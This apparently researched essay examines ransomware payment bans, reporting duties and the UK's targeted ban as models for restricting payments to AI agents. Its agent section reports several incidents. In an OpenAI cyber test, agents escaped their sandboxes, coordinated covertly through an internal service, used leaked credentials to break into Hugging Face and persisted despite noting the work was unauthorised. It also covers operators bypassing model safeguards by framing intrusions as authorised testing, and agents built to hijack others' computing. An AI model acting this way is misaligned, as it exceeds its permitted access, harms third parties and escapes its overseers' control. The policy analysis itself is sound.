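# Ransom payment bans and payment reporting as models for cutting off payments to AI agents

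## Ransomware, ransom payments and AI agents that handle money

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money. Governments have tried to make the crime less profitable by regulating the people who pay as well as pursuing the criminals. Some forbid certain organisations to pay, some require victims to report payments, and many forbid anyone to send money to criminals on a sanctions list. AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, raise a related problem because some can now buy, sell and hold money, and it is not always possible to find out who is responsible for them. No country appears to have enacted a rule against paying such an agent or taking its money. Ransomware is one of the few areas where governments have tried to stop ordinary organisations from paying someone they cannot identify, so its record may help show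 what such a rule would do.

### How an attack works and where the ransom goes

An attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 followed most of the usual steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026) describes the sequence, as reconstructed by the security company Bitdefender. Bitdefender could not establish how the intruders first got in. On 10 September they reached passwords stored in the schools' backup system. Over the following days they used a stolen administrator login to test connections to other machines, created two administrator accounts so that they could return, and copied 40 files about the schools' finances to a server they controlled. On 19 September they linked three separate school networks, so that one of their accounts worked across all of them. By the end they had encrypted 37 machines, scrambling the files so that only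 someone with the right key could read them.

The copied files matter as much as the locked machines, because the criminals can also threaten to publish them. Some gangs now make only that threat and lock nothing, which is called data-only extortion. In July 2026 researchers at Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to a partner of The Gentlemen, a Russian-speaking gang, with 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies, according to *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, from the Finnish outlet ETN. The operator had stopped encrypting files, and used an AI model to read what he had stolen, write a "pressure report" on each company and estimate how much it would agree to pay. Good backups let a victim restore locked files but can't prevent a leak, and a victim who pays to prevent one has only the criminals' promise not to publish. The coming British ban on ransom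 payments will also cover data-only extortion, according to Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), which cites the BBC.

A ransom usually passes through several firms before it reaches a criminal. The intruders leave a note with a way to contact them. Many victims then hire a negotiator, a firm that asks the gang to unlock a sample file as proof and bargains over the price. An insurer may recommend the negotiator and reimburse the payment. Gangs mostly demand cryptocurrency, which few hospitals or manufacturers keep, so the victim's bank sends ordinary money to a crypto exchange, a firm that swaps it for bitcoin or another token. The exchange or the negotiator then sends the tokens to the address in the note, a string of characters that works roughly like an account number.

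The gang then divides the money. The 3AM group, whose software locked the schools' machines, runs ransomware as a service, in which a core team writes the locking software and leases it to affiliates, who break in and share the proceeds, as ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* explains. The core team and the affiliates must each still find an exchange willing to turn their tokens into spendable money.

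The banks, insurers, negotiators and exchanges along this route are intermediaries between payer and payee. Like the victim, they generally have names, licences and offices. The owner of the bitcoin address usually has none that anyone can find, so a rule on ransom payments has to work mainly at the victim's end. Financial firms have noticed that this could expose them to liability. The UK government's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) includes feedback asking who would be liable if a victim asked a bank to process a payment that turned out to be illegal.

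### Four kinds of rule

A ban makes paying a ransom unlawful, either for everyone in a country (an economy-wide ban) or only for some organisations (a targeted ban). The British government announced a targeted ban in December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It covers public bodies and critical national infrastructure, meaning services such as power and transport whose failure would harm the whole country. The standard worry about targeted bans is displacement, a shift of attacks towards organisations that can still pay.

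An approval step requires victims to notify the government, or get its permission, before they pay. The UK government proposed one in 2025, called a "payment prevention regime". Victims who intended to pay would have reported this and received advice, and officials would then have reviewed the payment. Officials could have blocked it if the money might go to sanctioned criminals or if it would break terrorist finance law. Otherwise, the decision would have stayed with the victim. The government said it would not be approving payments, so a decision not to block one would have meant only that officials had found no grounds to object.

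Under a payment reporting rule, a victim may pay a ransom but must tell the government afterward, as Australian law requires of some businesses. An incident report differs because the victim must file it whether or not it pays. The reports that the Cabinet Office plans to require from medium and large British businesses are incident reports, since they are meant to record every attack.

Sanctions forbid dealings with people and groups on a government list. They apply to every payer in the country that imposes them, and whether a payment is forbidden depends on who receives it. Britain has listed 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office, and paying any of them is unlawful. But victims seldom know who wrote the ransom note. This creates a legal risk in the United States, where civil sanctions law imposes strict liability, so the authorities can penalise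 a payer who did not know the recipient was on the list.

### Agents that can spend, and whose they are

An AI agent is typically a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result so the model can propose the next action. What the agent can do depends on the access its operator gives it. An agent with a card number, a bank login or the secret key to a crypto wallet can make payments. For example, someone might set an agent to reorder printer paper whenever the price falls below a limit, and never look at the individual purchases. Receiving money requires even less access, because any program can generate a crypto address without opening an account.

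The principal is the person or company that an agent acts for and that is responsible for it. An agent is unidentified when the other party to a transaction, or the payment firm, cannot establish who the principal is. An agent can be identified to one party but not another, as when the bank that issued a card knows whose agent is using it and the shop does not. An agent is rogue when it acts outside the control of the people who built or run it. A rogue agent's principal may be known to everyone, and many unidentified agents do what their principals want.

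Criminals' agents are a good example of the latter. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes files recovered by Sophos, another security company, which show how the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents logins and targets and left them to search victims' networks for passwords. The operators got past the models' safeguards by presenting the break-ins as authorised security testing. They carried out the initial break-in and released the ransomware themselves. The models' developers would have objected, but the agents did the work their operators asked for. Such agents are tools of a crime, and it isn't useful to call them rogue. The operators are still unidentified, though Sophos calls the group GOLD OGRE and guesses from Cyrillic typing slips that its members speak Russian.

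Public discussion often blurs the difference between AI agents that have escaped their operators' control and agents that are merely operating where banks do not want them. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she described as the infiltration of banks by "rogue AI agents", according to a syndicated report on NDTV. She did not name the other companies or the banks, so it is unclear which kind of agent she meant. According to the same report, major US banks had been blocking third-party agents from making transactions inside customers' accounts, though many of those agents were presumably doing what the customer had asked.

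The clearest example of agents acting outside their instructions did not involve payments. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks found weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used it as a message board for sharing discoveries and, from 8 July, as a way out to the internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, and posted them for the others. Between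 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face production workers on which agents had run code and four private code repositories that they had downloaded.

The agents were looking for test answers. Of the tasks mentioned on the message board, 93 per cent were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer. Many kept going because they had read the test's public paper and code, which indicated that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the work was arguably unauthorised but carried on, and a few declined to take part. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's analysis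 as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

An agent can be rogue whether or not anyone knows whose it is. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. For about a week after the break-in, nobody had established whose agents they were. Identifying them did not change the fact that they had acted outside OpenAI's control. The intrusion also shows a problem for any rule that relies on checking identity, because the agents used real users' credentials and would have passed a check on whether the login was valid.

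### Why money comes into it

The argument for cutting off rogue agents' money is that they need computing power to run. An agent that had escaped its operator would have to get that power from someone, and if it had to pay, it would need an income. A rule that stopped people from paying it or selling to it could therefore, in principle, shut it down.

An agent can also steal computing power. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Symantec, a security firm, set up a decoy AI service to study attackers and captured an agent's instructions. The agent was designed to search the internet for exposed AI services, run on them at their owners' expense, and carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval. A separate request contained a script for installing software that mines Monero, a cryptocurrency, on other people's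 machines. The decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, so this is evidence of what the agent was designed to do, not that it succeeded. The agent had human operators, but the technique does not require them.

A payment rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI paid for the electricity. The sums can also be very small. In the Gentlemen case, the AI model fees were between 40 cents and 4 dollars per target company, excluding servers and purchased logins, according to ETN. A payment rule would probably hinder a rogue agent that had to rent its computing honestly, but it would do much less to stop one that could steal.

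### Three payments that a rule might cover

Three quite different transactions fall under "payments with AI agents", and ransomware law is a closer guide to some of them than to others.

A person may pay an agent for goods or work. For example, a company might find an agent online that cleans up spreadsheets and send the fee to a crypto address. As with a ransom, the money goes to an unknown party, but the company is not under duress and can use another service. A rogue agent might also earn money this way. Of the four kinds of rule, sanctions are the closest fit because they restrict payments according to who receives them. But they depend on listing recipients by name, which isn't possible for an unidentified agent.

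Ransomware rules offer almost no guidance for businesses that accept payment from an agent, since in a ransom the party accepting the money is the criminal. The identity checks that banks and exchanges make before taking on a customer are a better precedent. These payments may be the most important ones to block when cutting off a rogue agent, because a firm that rents out computing and refuses the agent's money denies it the computing it needs. A broad rule on these payments would also do the most damage to ordinary trade, since it would apply to every shop that sells to a customer's shopping agent.

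Victims may pay an AI agent that extorts them. In mid-2026 the security firm Sysdig described an operation, run by an operator it named JADEPUFFER, that it assessed to be the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by a language model. The agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server, then moved on to its real target and attacked the database there. The extortion attempt was badly flawed. The agent did not keep the key, so payment could not have recovered the data. The bitcoin address in the ransom note was a sample from bitcoin's developer documentation, which the model had probably reproduced from its training data, as Forkast reported. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel pointed out that an unskilled person was still directing the model, according to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026).

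So far, people have been behind the AI agents that take part in extortion. As long as that holds, paying such an agent is paying a ransom, and the existing kinds of rules apply with little change. The British proposal of 2025 would stop the organisations it covers from paying a "threat actor" after a ransomware attack, and it should make no difference to a hospital whether a person or a model wrote the ransom note. An extorting agent with nobody behind it would be harder to cover. Governments would have no person to put on a sanctions list, and a lawyer could dispute whether software counts as a threat actor.

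## How a payment ban is meant to reduce criminals' income

In March 2018 hackers demanded $51,000 to unlock the city of Atlanta's computers. The city refused, and rebuilding its systems cost $17 million. *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (Dey and Lahiri, 2021) cites the case to explain that many victims pay because it is often much cheaper than recovering without paying. But ransoms also finance further attacks and show gangs that attacking works, and most of the resulting damage falls on other organisations, which economists call an externality. This externality led Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, to ask whether governments should penalise organisations that pay. A ban is meant to make each victim consider the harm its payment does to later victims.

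### What an attack earns

Let q be the chance that a victim pays, R the average ransom among victims who pay, and c what one attack costs the gang. The gang's average profit per attack is qR − c. Suppose, for illustration, that three victims in ten pay, the average ransom is $200,000 and an attack costs $10,000. An attack then brings in $60,000 on average, for a profit of $50,000.

Suppose a government bans 5 per cent of victims from paying, and the ban stops 90 per cent of the payments those victims would have made. If gangs can't tell which victims the ban covers, they lose 4.5 per cent of their income. The average attack brings in $57,300 instead of $60,000, which is unlikely to drive anyone out of the business.

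If gangs can tell which organisations are bound by the ban, a sensible gang would leave them alone, because attacking one yields only $6,000 on average, less than the attack costs. It would attack others instead, which are still worth $60,000 each. If it carries out as many attacks as before, its income doesn't change, and the other 95 per cent of organisations suffer about 5 per cent more attacks. If gangs can't tell who is bound, the ban reduces their income a little but doesn't protect any particular organisations. Britain's ban will probably have some of both effects, because anyone can recognise a hospital or a council but the list of bound infrastructure operators is unpublished.

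Zorz reports that some participants in an early 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, doubted that gangs would make the distinction, arguing that most attackers are opportunists who don't specifically target Britain. That seems right about how attacks begin, but an opportunist still learns whose network it is before doing most of the work. The average price of access to a victim's network on criminal markets was $439 in early 2026, down from about $1,400 three years earlier, according to Darkweb IQ figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. A gang that paid that price and then discovered the network belonged to a hospital that can't legally pay would lose little by moving on.

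The workshop's other doubt is harder to answer, because British victims are probably only a single-digit percentage of the world's total and the ban will apply to only some of them. The 5 per cent in the example is therefore probably too high.

To remove the profit, a ban would have to cut average income per attack from $60,000 to $10,000, which means stopping about 83 per cent of payments. If 90 per cent of the victims it covered obeyed, it would have to cover about 93 per cent of victims worldwide. If fewer than 83 per cent obeyed, the average attack would remain profitable even if the ban covered every victim in the world.

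A ban must stop a share of payments equal to 1 − c/(qR), so the target rises as attacks get cheaper. If an attack cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, a ban would have to stop 98 per cent of payments. The falling price of access makes attacks cheaper, as do AI tools like those of the Gentlemen operator, who spent at most $4 per company on model fees.

### When a victim would still pay

In the simplest account, a victim will break a payment ban if paying avoids a loss greater than the ransom plus the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a manufacturer faces a $200,000 ransom and would avoid $1 million of losses by paying it. The expected fine would have to exceed $800,000 to deter the manufacturer. If the authorities discover one illegal payment in four, the fine itself would have to exceed $3.2 million.

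To deter a victim in Atlanta's position, the expected fine would have to be nearly $17 million, assuming that payment would have avoided the whole bill. Many organisations would obey a law without doing this calculation, and public bodies probably more than most. But payments can be hard to detect, which weakens a ban. Dey and Lahiri point out that victims often split large ransoms into smaller cryptocurrency payments, which pass through several accounts before they reach the attacker. They also describe Proven Data Recovery, a firm that claimed to clean up infections with its own technology while secretly paying the ransoms and charging its clients a premium. A victim who hires such a firm might break a ban without knowing it.

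How much loss a victim avoids by paying also depends on whether the criminals keep their word. When police took down LockBit, then a major ransomware group, in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, writes in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that many lawyers and incident responders had been recommending payment because they assumed LockBit had a financial incentive to honour its promises. It also describes a similar failure in June 2026, when hackers stole customer records through the software supplier Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have kept samples.

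### What models of kidnapping add

Among older crimes, kidnapping for ransom is the closest to ransomware, and economists had modelled it long before ransomware existed. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts the game in Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). In this version, a criminal decides whether to lock a victim's files and names a price. The victim agrees or offers less. The further the offer falls below the price, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in anger. If he doesn't destroy them, he chooses whether to accept the offer, and there is some chance that the police catch him.

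Working backwards from the last step, Cartwright and colleagues derive the criminal's best demand. If the chance of capture is negligible, it is W × a/(1 + a), where W is the files' value to the victim and a is the victim's estimate of the chance that the criminal will destroy the files if offered nothing. If the files are worth $600,000 and that chance is one half, the criminal demands $200,000 and the victim pays in full. If the victim has good backups, W is close to zero and there is no point in attacking. If the victim is sure that the criminal would never destroy the files, the demand also falls to zero, because a criminal with nothing to gain from refusing would accept any offer.

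Cartwright and colleagues don't model a ban, but a fine can be added to their game as a reduction in what recovery is worth to a victim who pays. An expected fine of $90,000 would lower the value of recovery from $600,000 to $510,000 and the gang's best demand from $200,000 to $170,000. The victim would still pay. Gangs could therefore respond to a modest fine by lowering their demands, and the ban would make ransoms smaller but not much rarer. This would reduce criminal income somewhat but do little for the organisations under attack.

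The model also helps explain why extortion over stolen data has become a weaker business. Victims won't pay a criminal they expect to keep their files, so he has a reason to build a reputation for returning them. A victim can test whether a decryption key works but can't check whether a criminal has deleted his copy of the data, and after LockBit, victims have good reason to doubt that he has.

The paper also adapts a second kidnapping model, in which a government faces terrorists who take hostages. Because the same government decides every time, it suffers from its own concessions and may gain by refusing. Ransomware victims are separate organisations, each of which usually decides once and has little reason to protect the others. A ban in effect gives all these decisions to a single government.

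Governments do not always refuse to pay, though. Cartwright and colleagues cite research finding that democratic governments are more likely to meet terrorists' ransom demands before elections. A minister who had banned ransom payments would face similar pressure to allow one while a hospital's systems were down.

Evidence about kidnapping applies only partly to ransomware. Kidnappers have to hold a hostage somewhere, usually within reach of some police force, whereas ransomware gangs often work from countries that won't pursue them. Ransomware attempts also cost much less. In the terrorism model, adapted to ransomware, better security deters criminals only if their expected losses from failed attempts outweigh the expected ransom. With a $200,000 ransom and a loss of $10,000 on each failed attempt, about 95 per cent of attempts would have to fail. Cartwright and colleagues think defences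 this good are unlikely, and recommend subsidies for security spending or backups.

### Whether victims as a group would gain

Dey and Lahiri asked whether a ban would make victims better off. They modelled two firms that each face a risk of a breach in every period. A breached firm can pay the ransom, or refuse and bear a larger loss. Each payment raises the risk to both firms in the next period. Neither firm can see whether the other has paid, so they can't keep to an agreement to refuse.

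The result depends on how much more it costs to refuse than to pay. Dey and Lahiri draw their charts for a basic breach risk of 10 per cent per period, with a dollar of loss in the next period counting as 90 cents today. Suppose also that each payment adds another 10 percentage points to the next period's risk. Putting those values into their formulas gives the following outcomes:

| Extra cost of refusing, compared with the ransom | What the firms do without a ban | Effect of a ban |
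| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 10% | Both refuse | None |
| About 10% to 11% | One pays and the other refuses | Total losses fall, but the payer is worse off |
| About 11% to 22% | Both pay | Both are better off |
| Above about 22% | Both pay | Both are worse off |

The third row is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of a ban have in mind. Each firm pays because that is best for itself, but both end up worse off than if both had refused. This row covers a narrow range, though. Atlanta's refusal cost more than 300 times the ransom, which puts it far into the last row, where paying is better for both firms even after counting the extra attacks it encourages.

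Dey and Lahiri conclude that a complete ban could be "an overkill", particularly because governments can't observe what refusal would cost each victim. They prefer partly compensating firms that don't pay, which makes refusal cheaper, or taxing ransoms, which makes payment more expensive. The tax could fund the compensation. They suggest compensating each firm only once and requiring it to spend part of the money on better recovery systems.

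Dey and Lahiri assume only two firms, so each payer bears half of the extra risk it creates. In a population of thousands it would bear almost none, so firms would start paying at a much lower extra cost of refusing. The point above which paying is better for the group would stay the same, because it depends on the total extra risk. A ban would therefore help in more cases at the bottom of the range. Their more important assumption is that attackers never give up, so even universal refusal only brings the risk back to its basic level of 10 per cent. If a ban were broad enough to make attacks unprofitable, as in the 83 per cent calculation, the benefit could be far larger than their model allows. A ban that binds a few per cent of the world's victims wouldn't get close to that point, and for such a ban their pessimism seems to me about right for the victims with the most to lose.

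### Payments have stagnated without a general ban

Victims have become much less willing to pay, although no general ban forces them to refuse. Ransomware gangs' income appears to have stayed flat from 2024 to 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that they received about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record, close to its first estimate of $813 million for 2024. It later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million in the same way. The 8 per cent fall between the current estimates may therefore disappear.

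The share of victims who paid fell much more steeply. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures as 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023, about 63 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. The 2025 drop may be overstated. It coincided with a 50 per cent rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data. Chainalysis's own report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, warns that some of these claims are false. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Invented victims never pay, so counting them makes the payment rate look lower than it is.

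Companies that work directly with victims avoid this problem, but they see only their own clients. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) put the share of its clients who paid at about 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, after years of between 25 and 35 per cent. Coveware reported a further record low for the second quarter of 2026, when 15 per cent of clients facing data-only extortion paid. The security consultancy S-RM saw the opposite trend. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of S-RM's ransomware victims paid in 2025, up from 14 per cent in 2024. The sources broadly agree that only a minority of victims now pays, but not on whether the share is still falling.

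Even if the figures are rough, this decline would reduce criminals' income far more than a targeted ban could in the earlier example. With a $200,000 ransom, a fall in the payment rate from 78.9 to 28.8 per cent would cut the average income from an attack by about $100,000, compared with $2,700 for the ban on 5 per cent of victims.

Yet gangs' total income barely changed, because they claimed more attacks and received larger payments. The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Gangs could respond the same way to a ban that lowered the payment rate further.

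The record of the gang CL0P shows how far a low payment rate can go before it hurts. CL0P buys a flaw in widely used business software that the maker doesn't yet know about, copies data from as many of the software's users as it can, and then extorts each of them. Coveware's estimates for its campaigns are as follows:

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
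| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None among Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | No estimate | Among the lowest of any CL0P campaign |

The payment rate in the MOVEit campaign was a tenth of the Accellion rate, but the estimates imply that 50 to 75 organisations paid, more than in either earlier campaign. The flaw behind the Accellion attack reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, so a gang that uses such a flaw against thousands of victims can recover the cost even if very few pay, and the method stopped working only when almost nobody did.

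Coveware attributes the change mainly to what victims learned from experience. Paying to suppress stolen data doesn't remove their legal duty to notify the people affected or make lawsuits much less likely, and gangs often keep the data anyway. Better backups also reduced the need for decryption keys. Chainalysis also credits police action against gangs and their suppliers, and regulatory scrutiny that discourages payment. A ban could still be useful, but a country that introduces one now can't credit it with a decline that began years earlier.

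The decline also changes whom a ban would affect. Organisations that could refuse without much harm have mostly stopped paying, so those that still pay are likely to include many with the most to lose. Coveware found that the largest payments in late 2025 typically came from victims who needed a decryption key and had no other way to limit the disruption to their business. In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, a few law firms paid a group called Silent Ransom large sums to keep stolen client files private, which helped push Coveware's average payment to $1.88 million while the median was $150,000. A ban might do relatively little harm in cases like these, since the victim gets only a promise it cannot verify, but it could cause large losses for a victim whose operations have stopped.

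Total ransom payments are also a poor measure of the harm that ransomware does. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which halted production in several countries, caused about $2.5 billion of economic damage. That is roughly three times the total paid that year to all the ransomware gangs Chainalysis tracks. If a ban reduced payments by a few per cent but left one more company of that size unable to recover quickly, the damage could easily exceed the money kept from criminals.

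## The British ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure

Britain's government has spent almost two years preparing a ban on ransom payments, but it is still not law. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, opened a consultation on 14 January 2025 that proposed a targeted ban, an approval step for victims outside the ban, and a duty to report attacks. By December 2026 ministers had kept the ban, dropped the approval step and narrowed the reporting duty.

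All three proposals started from the fact that British police cannot reach most of the gangs. Jamie MacColl, a RUSI researcher, described the Home Office's view as "we can't arrest our way out of the problem", according to TechInformed's coverage of a RUSI panel on the plans. Officials thought they could still stop the payments because the payers are in Britain.

### From consultation to announcement

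The consultation closed on 8 April 2025, shortly before a series of cyber attacks on British retailers. On 22 July the government summarised the responses in the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) and said it would continue developing all three measures. Progress then slowed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* (2025), Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the legislation would come "when parliamentary time allows" and that he was still seeking agreement across government. He also said that Britain was talking to allies interested in similar bans.

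The Cabinet Office announced the ban on 3 December 2026. It promised further measures the following week in an already delayed National Cyber Action Plan and said a National Security Bill would turn the measures into law. The government does not appear to have published either document since. Nobody outside government can know the ban's exact wording until the bill appears, and ministers have not given a start date.

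### Whom the ban would bind

The ban would cover the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, as well as operators of critical national infrastructure. In the consultation, the Home Office limited the infrastructure group to operators overseen by a regulator or another official body. Government departments already have a policy of not using taxpayers' money to pay ransoms. The ban would give this policy legal force and extend it to other public bodies and private infrastructure operators.

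The ban may change little for public bodies. Alan Woodward, of the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security, said that British public authorities are not known to pay, according to Health Tech World's *UK to ban ransom payments by public bodies*. The British Library, for example, neither engaged with its attackers nor paid them after an attack in October 2023 destroyed its technology infrastructure, its chief executive, Rebecca Lawrence, said in the UK government's *UK to lead crackdown on cyber criminals with ransomware measures*. If Woodward is right, most of the payments the ban prevents would be ones that private infrastructure operators would otherwise have made.

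His observation also weakens the case for deterrence, because gangs attack British public bodies even though they already have little to gain from it. Woodward suggested that some criminals may not know that these bodies refuse to pay. If so, a well-publicised law could be useful even if it changed nobody's behaviour in Britain.

The ban would also cover data-only extortion. Otherwise a gang could copy a hospital's records, lock nothing and collect a lawful payment.

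It is less clear whether the ban will cover suppliers. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a medical testing company, disrupted London hospitals and delayed thousands of outpatient appointments and non-emergency procedures. In the consultation, 62 per cent of respondents wanted the ban to cover companies that supply public bodies and infrastructure operators, and 27 per cent did not. Some respondents who wrote at length argued that including suppliers could turn the targeted ban into something close to an economy-wide one. Others said that leaving suppliers out would make them targets. Both points seem right to me. The Home Office promised only to work on the most suitable approach, and the Cabinet Office did not mention suppliers in its announcement.

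Respondents also asked about companies with headquarters abroad. If a British power company belongs to a foreign group, the parent could pay the ransom from its own accounts. A ban that covers only payments made in Britain would do little to prevent this, and the government has not said whether the law will apply to payments made overseas.

Organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, Zorz reported, citing the BBC. The government has not said how large the fines will be or who will enforce them. In December 2025, Jarvis spoke of sparing people a choice between closing a hospital and going to jail, so he was apparently considering tougher penalties then. The size of the fine matters most for private operators, which may lose millions by refusing to pay.

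The main financial support is £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Those that report an attack to the police can also get help from specialist officers. But most of the organisations the ban covers are not small businesses, so the £90 million is better suited to protecting the firms that gangs might turn to instead. In the consultation, 79 per cent of respondents said that tailored support after an attack would help organisations comply, and many asked for money to replace old IT systems. The November Budget separately provided £154 million for cyber defence, including £60 million for a national system that will use AI agents to defend British networks.

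### What respondents wanted

The Home Office received 273 responses and based its percentages on the 233 that followed its survey. Organisations sent 57 per cent of these and individuals 39 per cent. More than half of the organisations had at least 250 staff. The other 40 responses were letters, emails and other documents, and the longer ones came mainly from financial, insurance and membership bodies. The percentages therefore leave out many of the firms that handle or reimburse ransom payments. The Home Office also warned that respondents chose to take part and do not represent the public or organisations in general.

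Ministers have often cited the finding that nearly three quarters of respondents supported the targeted ban. That was 72 per cent of 231 answers, or about 166 people and organisations, while 23 per cent were against. Support varied a good deal between groups:

| Share of respondents who | All | Individuals | Organisations | Infrastructure and public sector | Everyone outside those sectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
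| Supported the targeted ban | 72% | 81% | 65% | 82% | 69% |
| Thought it would reduce criminals' income | 68% | 70% | 65% | 74% | 66% |
| Thought it would deter attacks on those it binds | 60% | 68% | 54% | 79% | 54% |

Respondents whom the ban would cover were the most likely to believe in it. Judging by the percentages, they made up about a quarter of all respondents, or perhaps 50 or 60. A public body that already refuses to pay gives up very little under a ban and may hope that a law will persuade gangs to leave it alone. That could explain the enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether gangs would actually stay away.

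An economy-wide ban had much less support. A quarter of respondents wanted one, another quarter wanted to widen the targeted ban in some other way, and 37 per cent wanted neither. The government has since said that banning payments by all private companies would be disproportionate, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*.

Asked about penalties for breaching the ban, 44 per cent of respondents thought civil penalties suitable, 31 per cent thought criminal penalties suitable, and 7 per cent thought there should be none. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 37 per cent had other suggestions, such as punishing senior managers or publicly naming organisations that paid. Some objected that any penalty would punish victims or lead them to hide their payments. Forty-three per cent of respondents supported exceptions to the ban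 and 40 per cent opposed them.

### The approval step disappears

The government has weakened the proposed approval step for ransom payments more than any other part of the policy. Officials first wanted victims to obtain a licence before paying, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). By July 2025 they had settled for advance notice and a power to block some payments. In December 2026 Jarvis kept only a duty to disclose payments afterwards. Neither the Cabinet Office's announcement nor his written statement to Parliament mentioned the approval step.

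| | Plan in July 2025 | Announcement in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Ban on paying | Ban on paying |
| Other victims, before paying | Notify the government, which could block the payment | No duty |
| Other victims, after paying | Covered by the earlier notice | Medium and large organisations must disclose the payment |
| Reports of attacks | First report within 72 hours, fuller one within 28 days; coverage undecided | Same two stages, for medium and large organisations only |

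Ministers have not publicly explained the change, but the consultation suggests likely reasons. Only 47 per cent of respondents supported an approval step for everyone outside the ban, and 44 per cent opposed it. Support was 64 per cent among individuals but only 36 per cent among organisations, which would have had to use it most. Versions that applied only above a threshold, such as a set level of company turnover, had more opponents than supporters. Respondents also asked how quickly officials would decide and whether the government had enough staff to handle approvals for the whole economy.

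Waiting for a review could cost a victim more than the ransom. A factory that loses £1 million for each day it stands still would lose £3 million during a three-day review. A RUSI guest commentary made a similar point about small firms with the example of a local grocer whose card payments have stopped working. The grocer might be free to pay but would struggle to judge whether paying was sensible, and would have to notify the authorities and then find the cryptocurrency. Dropping the approval step spares the grocer the paperwork but also removes the official advice that would have come with it.

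The government gives up its chance to check where the money is going. Paying a criminal on the sanctions list remains illegal, but victims must now work out for themselves whether their attacker is on it. Enforcement has been thin, and Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Disclosing a payment afterwards can still help the police trace the money, but by then the gang has had time to move it.

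Victims who followed the approval process would also have received proof of this to show any firm handling the payment. This would have helped banks and negotiators, who risk unknowingly processing an illegal payment. The Home Office said in 2025 that it was still working out who would be liable in such cases.

### An unpublished list

The government will tell organisations if it classes them as critical national infrastructure but will not publish a definitive list, "for security reasons", according to a BBC report that Martin quotes. The concern is understandable, since a full list would show a hostile state which companies the country most depends on. But the ban is meant to make these companies less attractive to criminals, and it can't deter criminals who don't know that it applies.

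A gang can easily tell that the ban covers hospitals, councils and power stations. It is harder to tell with less obvious companies, such as one that maintains control systems for several water suppliers. A gang that looks up such a company will find its turnover and number of staff, but nothing to show that it can't legally pay.

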